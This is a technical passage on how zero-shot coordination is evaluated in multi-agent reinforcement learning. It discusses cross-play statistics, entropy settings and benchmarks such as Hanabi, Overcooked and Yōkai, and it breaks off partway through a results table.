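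Two-player results can't substitute for results with larger teams, because teams of separately trained agents may do far worse as they grow. Forkel and colleagues trained independent PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to play Hanabi with an ordinary setting for random exploration. Its self-play scores were above 24 for every team size, but its cross-play score fell from 15.45 with two players to 3.57 with three and about 0.3 with four or five.

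### The Hanabi experiment

Hu and colleagues' comparison of four training methods in two-player Hanabi became the model for later tests. All four build on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which Hu and Foerster designed to get high self-play scores (*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

An agent in training has to make some random moves to discover better ones, but random moves make it harder for its partner to infer anything from what it does. SAD addresses this by having the agent choose two actions at each step of training. The agent plays the first, which may be random, and its partner also sees the second, which is the action the agent currently rates highest. Random exploration stops after training, so the two actions become the same and the agents no longer need the extra information.

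The second method, SAD + OP, also applies Other-Play to the card colours. The third, SAD + AUX, adds an *auxiliary task* to training, in which the agent predicts whether each card in its hand is playable, safe to discard, or unknown. Hu and colleagues suggest that this encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. The fourth method, SAD + AUX + OP, uses both additions.

For each method, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three seeds each. They then played 10,000 games for every cell in the 12-by-12 matrix of agent pairings. If a team lost its last life, they still counted the cards it had already stacked.

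| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + OP | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods look equally good in self-play, where their scores differ by less than 0.2, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. The twelve agents differed in network design as well as seed, so the cross-play scores reflect both. With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with each other, and performance fell as the networks became more complex.

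The last column shows how much one agent can affect the average. Removing an agent from a 12-by-12 matrix removes 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells. For SAD + OP, this raises the average from 15.32 to 18.28, so the removed cells averaged about 0.5, which means that one agent failed almost completely with the other eleven. SAD + AUX also had an agent that averaged about 0.5 with the rest. With both OP and AUX added, the worst agent still averaged about 20.

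A minimum self-play score wouldn't have caught the two failing agents. The self-play scores for each method varied so little that every agent must have scored close to 24 with its own partner.

The average over the full matrix, including the worst agent, is the fairer estimate of the score a stranger can expect, because a designer who trains only one agent can't know whether it is the one that pairs badly with the others. Removing the worst agent shows how much of a low average comes from one run. A designer could instead train a dozen agents and submit one that works well with the rest, but that selection is then part of the learning rule. To test it, an evaluator would have to train several separate groups of a dozen, select one agent from each, and pair the selected agents.

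### Why 132 cells are not 132 results

Hu and colleagues give the cross-play score of SAD + OP as 15.32 ± 0.65. The second number is the *standard error*, an estimate of how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the experiment with new runs. The usual formula divides the standard deviation $s$ of the results by the square root of their number:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m(m-1)}}.$$

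This formula assumes that the $m(m-1)$ cells are independent, but each run appears in $2(m-1)$ of them. In the lever game, if run 1 matches run 2 and run 2 matches run 3, then run 1 must match run 3. In Hanabi, one agent with an unusual convention lowers the scores in 22 cells, and the formula treats these as 22 independent low scores. Forkel and colleagues point out that most earlier papers on zero-shot coordination, including Hu and colleagues', calculated their errors this way.

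*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* reports a version of the Yōkai code in which three of eight runs were much weaker than the rest. Eight runs form 28 pairs, of which 10 contain two strong runs and 18 contain at least one weak run. Suppose that two strong runs score 10 together and any pair with a weak run scores 0. The average over all pairs is then 3.57. Counting each pair in both seat orders gives 56 cells and a naive standard error of 0.65, so the result looks fairly precise. But the average depends heavily on how many of the eight runs turned out weak. With two weak runs it would be 5.36, and with four it would be 2.14.

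Forkel and colleagues propose using each run only once. The evaluator pairs run 1 with run 2, run 3 with run 4, and so on, and averages the two seats within each pair. This gives $K = m/2$ independent results $X_1, \dots, X_K$, for which the ordinary formulas are valid:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{XP}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} X_k, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_X}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $s_X$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ results. In the example, the eight runs give four pairs, and two or three of the pairs contain a weak run. The estimated cross-play score is then either 5 with a standard error of 2.9 or 2.5 with a standard error of 2.5. Both are vague, but the evidence from eight such runs really is vague.

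If the evaluator forms the pairs at random, weak runs appear in 18/28 of the pairs on average, exactly as in the full matrix. This weakens one of the reasons *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* gives for recommending this method, which is that weak runs take part in a disproportionate number of pairings when every run plays every other. Forkel and colleagues agree that the average over all cells is unbiased, and object only to the standard error.

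Using each run in only one pair also discards information. The full average equals the result of dividing the runs into separate pairs in every possible way and averaging the scores, so it is at least as precise as the score from a single division. With thirty runs of the lever game, the typical error is 0.015 for the full matrix and 0.08 for fifteen separate pairs.

A standard statistical method called the *jackknife* keeps the full average and corrects the error. The evaluator removes each run in turn, with its whole row and column, and recalculates the cross-play score from the remaining runs. If $\mathrm{XP}_{-i}$ is the score without run $i$, then

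$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{jack}}^2 = \frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathrm{XP}_{-i} - \mathrm{XP}\right)^2.$$

In the example with three weak runs, this gives 2.4, almost four times the naive figure.

The jackknife also allows a rough check of the Hanabi results. This standard error can never be smaller than the change from removing any single run, and Hu and colleagues published that change for the worst agent:

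| Method | Cross-play | Published standard error | Smallest possible jackknife error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| SAD + OP | 15.32 | 0.65 | 2.96 |
| SAD + AUX | 17.65 | 0.69 | 3.44 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 22.07 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

The improvement over plain SAD is far too large to be due to chance. But SAD + AUX leads SAD + OP by only 2.33 points, which is less than the error of either score. Adding Other-Play to SAD + AUX gains 4.42 points, only slightly more than the error of the SAD + AUX score. Twelve agents per method were enough to show that cross-play scores can be very low even when self-play scores stay near 24, but not enough to rank all four methods.

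Naive errors are most misleading when there are very few populations. For two populations of four agents each, Hu and colleagues report cross-play scores of 19.97 ± 0.06 and 20.16 ± 0.06. We can't tell from those errors how a third population would have scored, because the experiment contains only one independent pairing of populations.

### How many runs to train

The number of runs needed depends on how the scores are spread. A few runs are enough if most pairings score about the same, but cross-play scores often form clusters, as *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* observed in Yōkai. Pairs of runs with compatible conventions score well, other pairs score badly, and hardly any score near the average.

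The two-stage lever game is an extreme case. Other-Play has two optimal policies there, and a pairing averages 0.5 if both runs learned the same one and −0.5 if they didn't, so no pairing has the expected score of 0. With four runs, there is a one in eight chance that all of them learn the same policy. Every entry in the matrix is then 0.5, with no gap between self-play and cross-play and a standard error of zero. With eight runs, the chance falls to one in 128.

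Rarer conventions are easier to miss. If one run in five ends with a convention that clashes with the rest, a sample of four runs will miss it 41 per cent of the time, eight runs 17 per cent, and twelve runs 7 per cent. No formula for the standard error can correct for a cluster that never appeared in the sample. Publishing the whole matrix lets a reader see whether an average of 12 comes from pairings that all score about 12 or from a mixture of 0 and 24.

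*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses separate pairs, so each training run is in only one pair. The paper's method, MATE, lets each agent see where its partner is directing its attention. In a game where two players must pick the same one of five cards, the researchers trained 48 runs per method, enough for 24 pairs. MATE scored 0.823 in cross-play, with a standard error of 0.010. Picking at random would score 0.2, a gap so much larger than the standard error that more runs would be very unlikely to change the conclusion that MATE beats chance.

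*OvercookedV2* trained twelve runs per method, enough for six pairs. MATE scored 132.2 (standard error 3.0), Other-Play 116.8 (10.9) and ordinary self-play training 104.2 (17.8). A 95 per cent *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, it would contain the true average 95 per cent of the time. With six results and roughly bell-shaped variation, it extends about 2.6 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives about 124 to 140 for MATE, 89 to 145 for Other-Play and 58 to 150 for ordinary self-play. MATE had the highest average, but results from six pairs can't rule out that Other-Play is just as good on this layout.

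Researchers use few training runs because training takes much longer than testing. In Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, playing 5,000 games took about a quarter of a second, while a single training run took more than 40 hours for two players and more than 100 hours for five. Hu and colleagues played 10,000 games per pairing. Since two-player scores range from 0 to 25, that many games keeps the standard error from the shuffle of the cards below 0.13, whatever the agents do. Extra games would add almost no precision, and only new training runs can show which other conventions the method produces.

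Using each run only once takes more computing as teams grow, because every independent result needs $n$ new runs. Ten results for five-player Hanabi would take 50 runs and more than 5,000 hours of computing. Forkel and colleagues cite this computing time, along with comparability with earlier papers, as reasons for using the naive formula in their own main Hanabi table, which uses four or five runs per method. They report a two-player cross-play score of 24.45 with a standard error of 0.02, against a previous best of 24.30. All the pairings among those four runs scored close to 24.45, so the average for these agents is reliable. But if one run in ten ended with an incompatible convention, a sample of four runs would include no such run about two times in three.

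## Reading a high or low cross-play score

A cross-play score depends on the training settings and the game as well as on any ability the agents have to work with unfamiliar partners. In Overcooked's cramped room, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 259 with their own partners and 257 with agents from other runs, although nothing in their training prepared them for this. The layout has few good strategies, so agents from separate runs learn to play similarly. A high cross-play score in this layout is therefore little evidence for any particular learning rule.

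### A top Hanabi score from a standard algorithm

Forkel and colleagues found that independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which was not designed for zero-shot coordination, beat every specialised method in two-player Hanabi. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, while a clipping rule limits how much one batch can change the policy. "Independent" means that each agent learns from its own observations and treats its partners as part of the environment.

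PPO usually also gives agents a bonus for being unpredictable. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a policy is after a given history $\tau$:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \tau)\,\log \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

The entropy bonus is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The *entropy coefficient* $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts compared with the game's reward. Designers normally use the bonus to keep agents exploring. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which covers a four-player card game, agents trained without the bonus often gave one action a probability above 90 per cent, even in the ambiguous first trick. A moderate coefficient improved their play.

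Forkel and colleagues raised the coefficient in Hanabi from 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. After training, they made each agent always take its most likely action, a step they call *greedification*.

| Players | Self-play, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | Cross-play, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | Self-play, higher $\alpha$ | Cross-play, higher $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
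| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous leader was Off-Belief Learning, from 2021. Its agents choose actions as if all past moves had come from a fixed reference policy, initially a random one. A random player's hint carries only its literal content, so the agents can't develop private codes. Forkel and colleagues' own version scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play and 24.47 with three players. The three-player score is higher than PPO's 24.28 in the table, but a second PPO network, which processes public and private information separately, reached 24.55.

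Earlier papers reported that independent PPO coordinates badly across seeds in Hanabi and Overcooked. Forkel and colleagues' results suggest that much of the problem was a low entropy coefficient. In some Overcooked layouts, cross-play scores kept rising up to a coefficient of 0.50, whereas the earlier papers they checked used at most 0.1. An evaluator who gets a low score should therefore try a wide range of coefficients before blaming the algorithm.

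### Why more randomness makes separate runs agree

Consider two players who each pull one of two levers and earn 1 if they match. In ordinary self-play, a slight lean towards lever A makes A the better choice for the partner too, so the lean grows. The entropy bonus pushes both players back towards even odds. Training comes to rest where these forces balance, and at that point

$$\pi(a \mid \tau) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a \mid \tau)}{\alpha}\right),$$

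where $Q(a \mid \tau)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$. If both players pull A with probability $p$, then A is worth $p$ and B is worth $1-p$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a run settles on pulling one of the levers 86 per cent of the time, and which one depends on how it started. From $\alpha = 0.5$ upwards, the only solution is $p = 1/2$, so all runs end with the same policy.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold of this kind. Above it, training converges to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy treats symmetric options alike, because relabelling a resting point of training by a symmetry of the game gives another resting point, and there is only one. Agents from separate runs therefore have identical policies, and their cross-play score equals their self-play score.

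The theorem assumes that the policy is *tabular*, with a separate adjustable number for every action after every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also claimed convergence for ordinary steps with noisy estimates. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still expect it to be true. Their Hanabi agents use neural networks and learn from sampled games, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the evidence for those agents is experimental.

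In PPO, the entropy bonus affects only the action probabilities at the current step. Some other algorithms add future entropy to the return, which rewards agents for reaching situations where they can act at random. Forkel and colleagues built a game in which this encourages clashing conventions. Players who match on either of two risky actions get an extra round with ten meaningless options, and a higher entropy coefficient makes that round more attractive.

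Above the threshold, policies may be too random to play well, which is why greedification helps. The formula gives the highest probability to the action with the highest $Q$, so an agent only has to identify the best action during training, even if it doesn't choose it often.

### Simple games where high entropy fails

High entropy can fail when an action is valuable only with a partner who reliably does their part. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two players choose among three actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. The first two are interchangeable, so strangers do best by always choosing the third. But with a partner who acts almost at random, the first two are worth about 1 each and the third only about 2/3. High-entropy agents therefore end up choosing randomly between the first two and earn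 1.5 on average.

The ten-lever game has the same problem. If the partner pulls every lever about equally often, each of the nine equal levers gives an expected reward of about 0.1, and the odd lever gives about 0.09. Above the threshold, greedified agents choose among the nine and earn 0.11, while Other-Play agents choose the odd lever and earn 0.9.

Forkel and colleagues also tested a version of Cat and Dog in which removing the wall loses 3 points and ending the game earns 1. Agents trained with coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 learned to remove the wall and earned 7, the best result available to strangers. When the penalty for removing the wall was 8, removing it would still have earned 2, but high-entropy agents ended the game for 1. The formula above explains the difference. At $\alpha = 8$, a second player who can see the animal names it correctly only 71 per cent of the time, which makes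 seeing it worth about 6.8 points, enough to justify a penalty of 3 but not 8.

When removing the wall carried a smaller penalty and the coefficient was between 7.5 and 7.9, the first player already removed the wall, but the second player's response to the light was still arbitrary. The agents scored perfectly with each other because none of them used the light. A partner who used it would have exposed their conflicting responses, so a high cross-play score is evidence of coordination only in the situations that the tested agents bring about.

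### What is left to measure in Hanabi

The best two-player Hanabi agents now score within about half a point of the maximum of 25, and no policy can average 25 because some deals make a perfect score impossible. Hanabi can still be used to identify methods that coordinate badly, since agents trained from different seeds can score close to zero together, but it is now of little use for ranking the best methods. A new method that scores 24.5 may coordinate better with strangers than its predecessors or only play slightly better overall.

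Hanabi also makes some parts of coordination easy. The rules require hints to be true, each card stays in a known hand, and players don't have to decide when to stop. Ruhdorfer and colleagues built Yōkai to remove these simplifications.

### Whether Hanabi rankings carry over to Yōkai

In the two-player, nine-card game with the memory aid, all the methods that did well in Hanabi lost points when paired with agents from other runs. The scores below come from 12 seeds per method, with standard errors. The last two columns show how often a team that stopped early had grouped the cards correctly.

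| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Correct early stops, self-play | Correct early stops, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 92% | 50% |
| High-entropy PPO | 7.5 ± 0.1 | 4.1 ± 0.8 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 0.1 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 2.8 ± 0.3 | 89% | 78% |

(At each level of Off-Belief Learning, agents take the previous level's policy as their reference. Level 4 had the best cross-play score of the five levels tested.)

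Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that the Hanabi ranking is reversed in Yōkai. In Hanabi, high-entropy PPO ranks first, followed by Off-Belief Learning and then Other-Play. In Yōkai, Other-Play ranks first and Off-Belief Learning last. Only part of this reversal is well supported. Other-Play leads Off-Belief Learning by 2 points, far more than their standard errors, but it leads high-entropy PPO by 0.7 points, which is less than the latter's standard error of 0.8. Off-Belief Learning may rank lower in Yōkai partly because of the game's false hints, which make it harder to infer the cards from literal content.

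Off-Belief Learning's low cross-play score also reflects generally weak play, since it averages only 4.5 in self-play. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that Yōkai is hard specifically because of coordination, since agents can do well with their own partners and still fail with others. This is convincing where ordinary PPO drops from 7.5 in self-play to 1.6 in cross-play, but not for larger versions of the game. With sixteen cards, ordinary PPO scored 0.0 in both, so that test can't measure coordination because the agents haven't learned to play.

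With three players, high-entropy PPO scored 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play. The agents had learned to end the game on the first move, so they won only the 3 or 4 per cent of games in which the cards already lay in the right groups. Each win earns the maximum of 25. The agents met the usual requirement of doing as well with strangers as with their own partners, but their score was far below the 7.8 that ordinary PPO achieved in self-play.

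Ruhdorfer and colleagues also varied the symmetries used in Other-Play. With only the colours relabelled, agents scored 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play. With only the board rotated, they scored 6.4 and 4.8, and using both symmetries did not improve cross-play further. This suggests that runs clashed mainly over where to gather the cards. However, rotation also shows agents a wider variety of boards, so it may have helped by preparing them for unfamiliar positions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* addresses whether these Yōkai scores hold when the code changes.

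### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions

Gessler and colleagues distinguish three reasons why agents may score lower with strangers. Training may have settled on a poor strategy, a good strategy may fail in unfamiliar situations, or the agents may follow incompatible conventions. Their Button Game isolates the second reason. The first player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one that lights for a cat and one for a dog, so the lit bulb identifies the animal whichever button the player chose.

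The players don't need a convention, but self-play agents failed with partners they hadn't trained with. The second player had seen only the bulbs its training partner used, so it responded wrongly to other bulbs. When the second player instead trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random, it scored perfectly in every pairing.

To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked was of this kind, Gessler and colleagues used *state augmentation*:

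1. All pairings of ten separately initialised agents play some episodes, including pairings between different runs.
2. The program saves every tenth state from these episodes.
3. Each agent trains in self-play as usual, but its episodes start from randomly chosen saved states.
4. The program repeats this ten times, while the total amount of training stays the same as for ordinary agents.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play |
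|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had no meaningful gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In forced coordination, where the cooks have to pass items to each other, augmentation removed almost the whole gap. In the ring and the circuit, it more than doubled the cross-play score. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle varied states and is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

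That conclusion is too strong for the ring and the circuit, where agents still lose about a quarter of their self-play score when paired with new partners. In the ring, half of the augmented agents got the usual self-play scores, while some others found faster strategies that scored about 300. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from pairing fast agents with slower ones, and the two kinds may also follow different conventions.

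State augmentation is better suited to diagnosis than to training agents for a strict zero-shot test, because it uses states saved from all ten runs, and independent designers couldn't share such states. The agents never practise together, but each learns something from these states about where the others stand and leave their onions.

An evaluator can also run a check that needs no retraining. When a mixed pair gets stuck, the evaluator can restart the game from that state with two agents from the same training run. If they get stuck too, the state is the problem. If they carry on normally, the two runs probably follow different conventions. Agents with memory also need the preceding history, or the restart will be unfamiliar to them.

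### When players can see everything

In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, which makes clashes easier to repair. Gessler and colleagues argue that when every player sees the full state, each can work out a good joint plan from the current position, and the players fail only if their plans conflict immediately. Such conflicts are common in some games.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that can see a whole grid, start on the same square and have to spread out to four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and each self-play run learns its own assignment. Independent PPO scored 990 with partners from the same run and 77 with agents from other runs.

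Kang and colleagues then trained agents with partners that lost points for going near randomly chosen states. These partners had to find other routes to the goals, so the agents encountered many different goal assignments. The agents trained this way scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. The original agents therefore had enough information to avoid the clash, but they never learned in self-play to change goals when a teammate was already heading for the same one. A game where every player sees everything can still test coordination, provided it has many equally good ways to divide the work.

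### Overcooked with hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues redesigned Overcooked so that familiarity with many states would no longer be enough to score well in cross-play. In *OvercookedV2*, cooks see only the area around them, there are several ingredients, and the required recipe varies. In the new coordination layouts, only one cook can see the recipe. A correct delivery adds 20 points, and a wrong one can subtract 20.

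The layouts differ in how the uninformed cook can learn the recipe. In *grounded coordination*, the informed cook can give up some reward to press a button that reveals it. In *test-time protocol formation*, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In *demo cook*, there is neither a button nor this feedback, so the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

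The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for the simple version of each layout. *Fictitious Co-Play* trains an agent as a best response to a pool of self-play agents and their earlier saved copies.

| Method | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol | Demo cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| State augmentation | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
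| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Two cooks who did nothing would score 0, so a negative score means the agents did worse than if they had stood still. Gessler and colleagues saw in recorded episodes that self-play agents signaled the recipe by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Partners they had not trained with misread the signal and either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

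State augmentation left the average cross-play score below zero in the first two layouts, as expected if conventions were clashing. In the simple demo cook layout, it tripled the score, so unfamiliar states still explain much of the failure there. Although *OvercookedV2* was designed to test conventions, an evaluator can't assume that every layout does.

### Why the gap is not enough

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't show that agents play well, or even that they coordinate. Suppose two cooks use separate pots, ignore each other and never get in each other's way. Cooks from run A deliver two soups each, and cooks from run B deliver six. At 20 points per soup, the two runs score 80 and 240 in self-play, for an average of 160. A mixed pair delivers eight soups and also scores 160, so the gap is zero.

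The gap is zero here because each cook adds a fixed amount to the score whoever the partner is. If the first player from run $i$ contributes $f_i$ and the second player from run $j$ contributes $g_j$, then

$$M_{ij} = f_i + g_j, \qquad \mathrm{SP} = \mathrm{XP} = \bar f + \bar g,$$

where the bars denote averages over runs. This holds however good or bad the cooks are.

Agents can also have no gap because the game gives them nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows this limit of symmetry-based methods with a game in which agents try to pick the same one of five cards. Other-Play stops agents from always picking green or always picking the leftmost card, but doesn't help them choose the same card. If two agents treat all five cards alike and can't observe each other, they match one time in five, whether or not they trained together.

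Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi experiments include a similar case in a much larger game. PPO can judge an action by the rewards that followed it, which vary a lot between games, or by a learned prediction of future rewards, which varies less but may be wrong. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the mix. At 1, PPO relies fully on observed rewards, and at lower values it relies more on the prediction. If the prediction wrongly favours one colour, it can push a run towards an arbitrary convention. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and four seeds per setting, the average scores were:

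| $\lambda$ | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 | 7.94 | 16.49 |
| 0.80 | 24.51 | 16.18 | 8.33 |
| 0.90 | 24.47 | 24.48 | −0.01 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 14.96 | 14.96 | 0.00 |

Judged by the gap alone, $\lambda = 1$ looks as good as $\lambda = 0.9$, although it scores almost ten points less. Judged by self-play alone, $\lambda = 0.5$ looks as good as 0.9, although its agents do badly with strangers. (Four seeds leave much uncertainty about the low cross-play averages, for the reasons given in the previous section.)

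A method with a smaller gap between self-play and cross-play scores can still produce worse partners. In the simple demo cook layout, scores fell by 21 points from self-play to cross-play for Fictitious Co-Play and by 58 for state augmentation. But the Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 1 point with unfamiliar partners, while the state augmentation agents averaged 112. To choose between methods, an evaluator should compare cross-play scores first, then use the gap to look for the cause of a low score.

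A cross-play score is also easier to interpret alongside scores in the same game from agents that do nothing, agents that act at random, ordinary self-play agents and, in small games, the best policy available to strangers. The following table uses these reference scores to distinguish between likely explanations for a result.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play and cross-play both high, even for ordinary self-play agents | The game has few good strategies | Use a game in which ordinary self-play agents fail with strangers |
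| Both close to the maximum for several methods | The benchmark has little room left | Compare the methods in a game with a different structure |
| Self-play high, cross-play low, with some pairings near the self-play score and others near zero | Clashing conventions, if state augmentation doesn't help | Look for different signals or divisions of work in recorded games |
| Self-play high, cross-play low, with agents stalling or repeating actions | Unfamiliar states | Train from more varied starting states, or restart from the stuck state with agents from one run |
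| Cross-play changes sharply with $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ while self-play stays high | Training settings that encourage arbitrary conventions | Test a wide range of settings, then retrain with new seeds |
| Cross-play below the score for doing nothing | Agents act confidently on signals they misread | Count wrong deliveries, wrong guesses or failed early stops |
| Both moderate and nearly equal | Agents work separately, or training was too random to find a better joint strategy | Measure what each agent achieves alone, and compare with Other-Play or a lower $\alpha$ |
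| Both near zero, or near the score for random play | Agents haven't learned the game, or they end it at once | Check episode length and improve self-play before testing coordination |

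## Pairing agents from different implementations and algorithms

Agents that differ only in their random seeds share code, settings and a training method. Agents built by separate companies would share much less, so a good cross-play score between seeds may overstate how well those companies' agents would cooperate.

The two-stage lever game, where "repeat" and "switch" are both optimal under Other-Play, shows how large the error can be. Suppose one programmer's code always learns to repeat and another's always learns to switch. Each programmer trains several seeds, pairs them with each other, and finds that they average the best possible score, 0.5, with no gap between self-play and cross-play. But agents from different programmers average −0.5 when paired.

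### Different implementations of one learning rule

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* describes a test for this kind of failure, called *cross-implementation cross-play*. Suppose there are $K$ implementations of a learning rule, each trained with several seeds. Let $X_{km}$ be the average score when one agent comes from implementation $k$ and its partner from implementation $m$, leaving out pairs that trained together. The evaluator compares two averages:

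$$\text{within} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} X_{kk}, \qquad \text{across} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k \neq m} X_{km}.$$

In the example above, the average within implementations is 0.5 and the average across them is −0.5.

The researchers applied this test to Other-Play in Yōkai. They began with three kinds of neural network and two entropy coefficients, then varied details that programmers often handle differently, such as the initial weights, the number of layers, the discount factor, and whether the learning rate falls during training. This produced the 22 implementations mentioned earlier, with 176 policies. The eleven that passed the minimum self-play score all used networks with memory.

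Agents from these eleven implementations averaged 4.89 when paired within an implementation and 4.85 when paired across implementations. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, so the data are still compatible with a true gap of about 0.3 points. The second interval is probably too narrow, because each policy appears in ten pairings, one for each other implementation, and those pairings aren't independent. Even so, a failure as bad as the one in the lever example would have been obvious.

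This is good evidence that small coding choices don't ruin Other-Play in Yōkai, but it is a much weaker test than one with independent programmers. One team wrote every version, so the versions all reflect the same understanding of the method. Another team would have to decide for itself which symmetries to use, and that choice strongly affected Other-Play's scores in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' Yōkai experiments. The choice of symmetries isn't listed among the details that varied across the 22 implementations.

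Because half the implementations were dropped, the finding also covers only designers whose code works well. The researchers point out that they tested one game, one base algorithm (independent PPO) and one zero-shot coordination method. A single run took up to nine hours, so a broader study would have required a lot of computing time.

In Hanabi, adding Other-Play to Hu and colleagues' SAD agents raised their cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained their own SAD agents, which scored 14.12 without Other-Play and 11.35 with it. Differences in code or settings presumably explain the disagreement. Neither group paired its agents with the other's, so these scores don't measure cooperation across implementations. They do show that testing a learning rule in one implementation can be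 misleading about how much it helps in another.

### Cross-play between algorithms

Hanabi competitions in 2018 and 2019 already included a test with unrelated partners. The winning entry scored 20.6 out of 25 in the track where agents played with copies of themselves, and the winner of the mixed track scored 13.2. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, gave this kind of test a formal definition. If $\alpha$ is a training algorithm and $C$ the set of algorithms in the experiment, they distinguish three cross-play scores:

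- *Cross-play within an algorithm* pairs agents from separate runs of $\alpha$. This is the usual cross-play score.
- *Cross-play between algorithms* pairs an agent trained with $\alpha$ with agents trained by the other algorithms in $C$.
- The *one-sided score* pairs an agent trained with $\alpha$ only with agents whose algorithms weren't designed for playing with strangers. If $B$ is the set of those algorithms, the score is

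$$J_{\text{one-sided}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \alpha,\; \rho \sim \beta,\; \beta \in B}\left[J(\pi, \rho)\right].$$

Lucas and Allen introduced the one-sided score because the choice of algorithms can bias the score between algorithms. If most of the algorithms in the set are methods for zero-shot coordination, those methods may have an advantage simply because they are often paired with each other.

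They also proposed a training method, Any-Play, intended to do better on the wider tests. At the start of each training game, one player receives a random number $z$ between 1 and $N$. The other player doesn't see the number and has to guess it from how its partner plays. Both players receive the reward

$$R = R_{\text{game}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid o),$$

where $q(z \mid o)$ is the probability that the second player assigns to the correct number, given what it has observed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the PPO setting discussed earlier.) The first player therefore learns $N$ recognisably different ways to play well, and the second learns to cooperate with all of them. Only the second player takes part in the test.

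In a version of Cat and Dog, the method worked perfectly with $N = 4$ numbers. The first player had four actions and used them all to convey the number, so its actions carried no information about the animal. The second player learned to name the animal only after its partner had given up 5 points to reveal it, which is the best policy for strangers. With two, three, five or six numbers, some pairs of agents still failed to coordinate. A designer would have to know in advance which $N$ suits the game.

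For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen added Any-Play to SAD, with and without its auxiliary task (AUX), and trained twelve agents of each kind. They paired these with 104 existing agents trained by seven other algorithms. The seven include *independent Q-learning*, in which each agent estimates the return of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment, and *value decomposition networks*, which add up the agents' separate estimates to predict the team's return. The 128 agents played about 41 million games in total.

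| Method | Self-play | Within algorithm | Between algorithms | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
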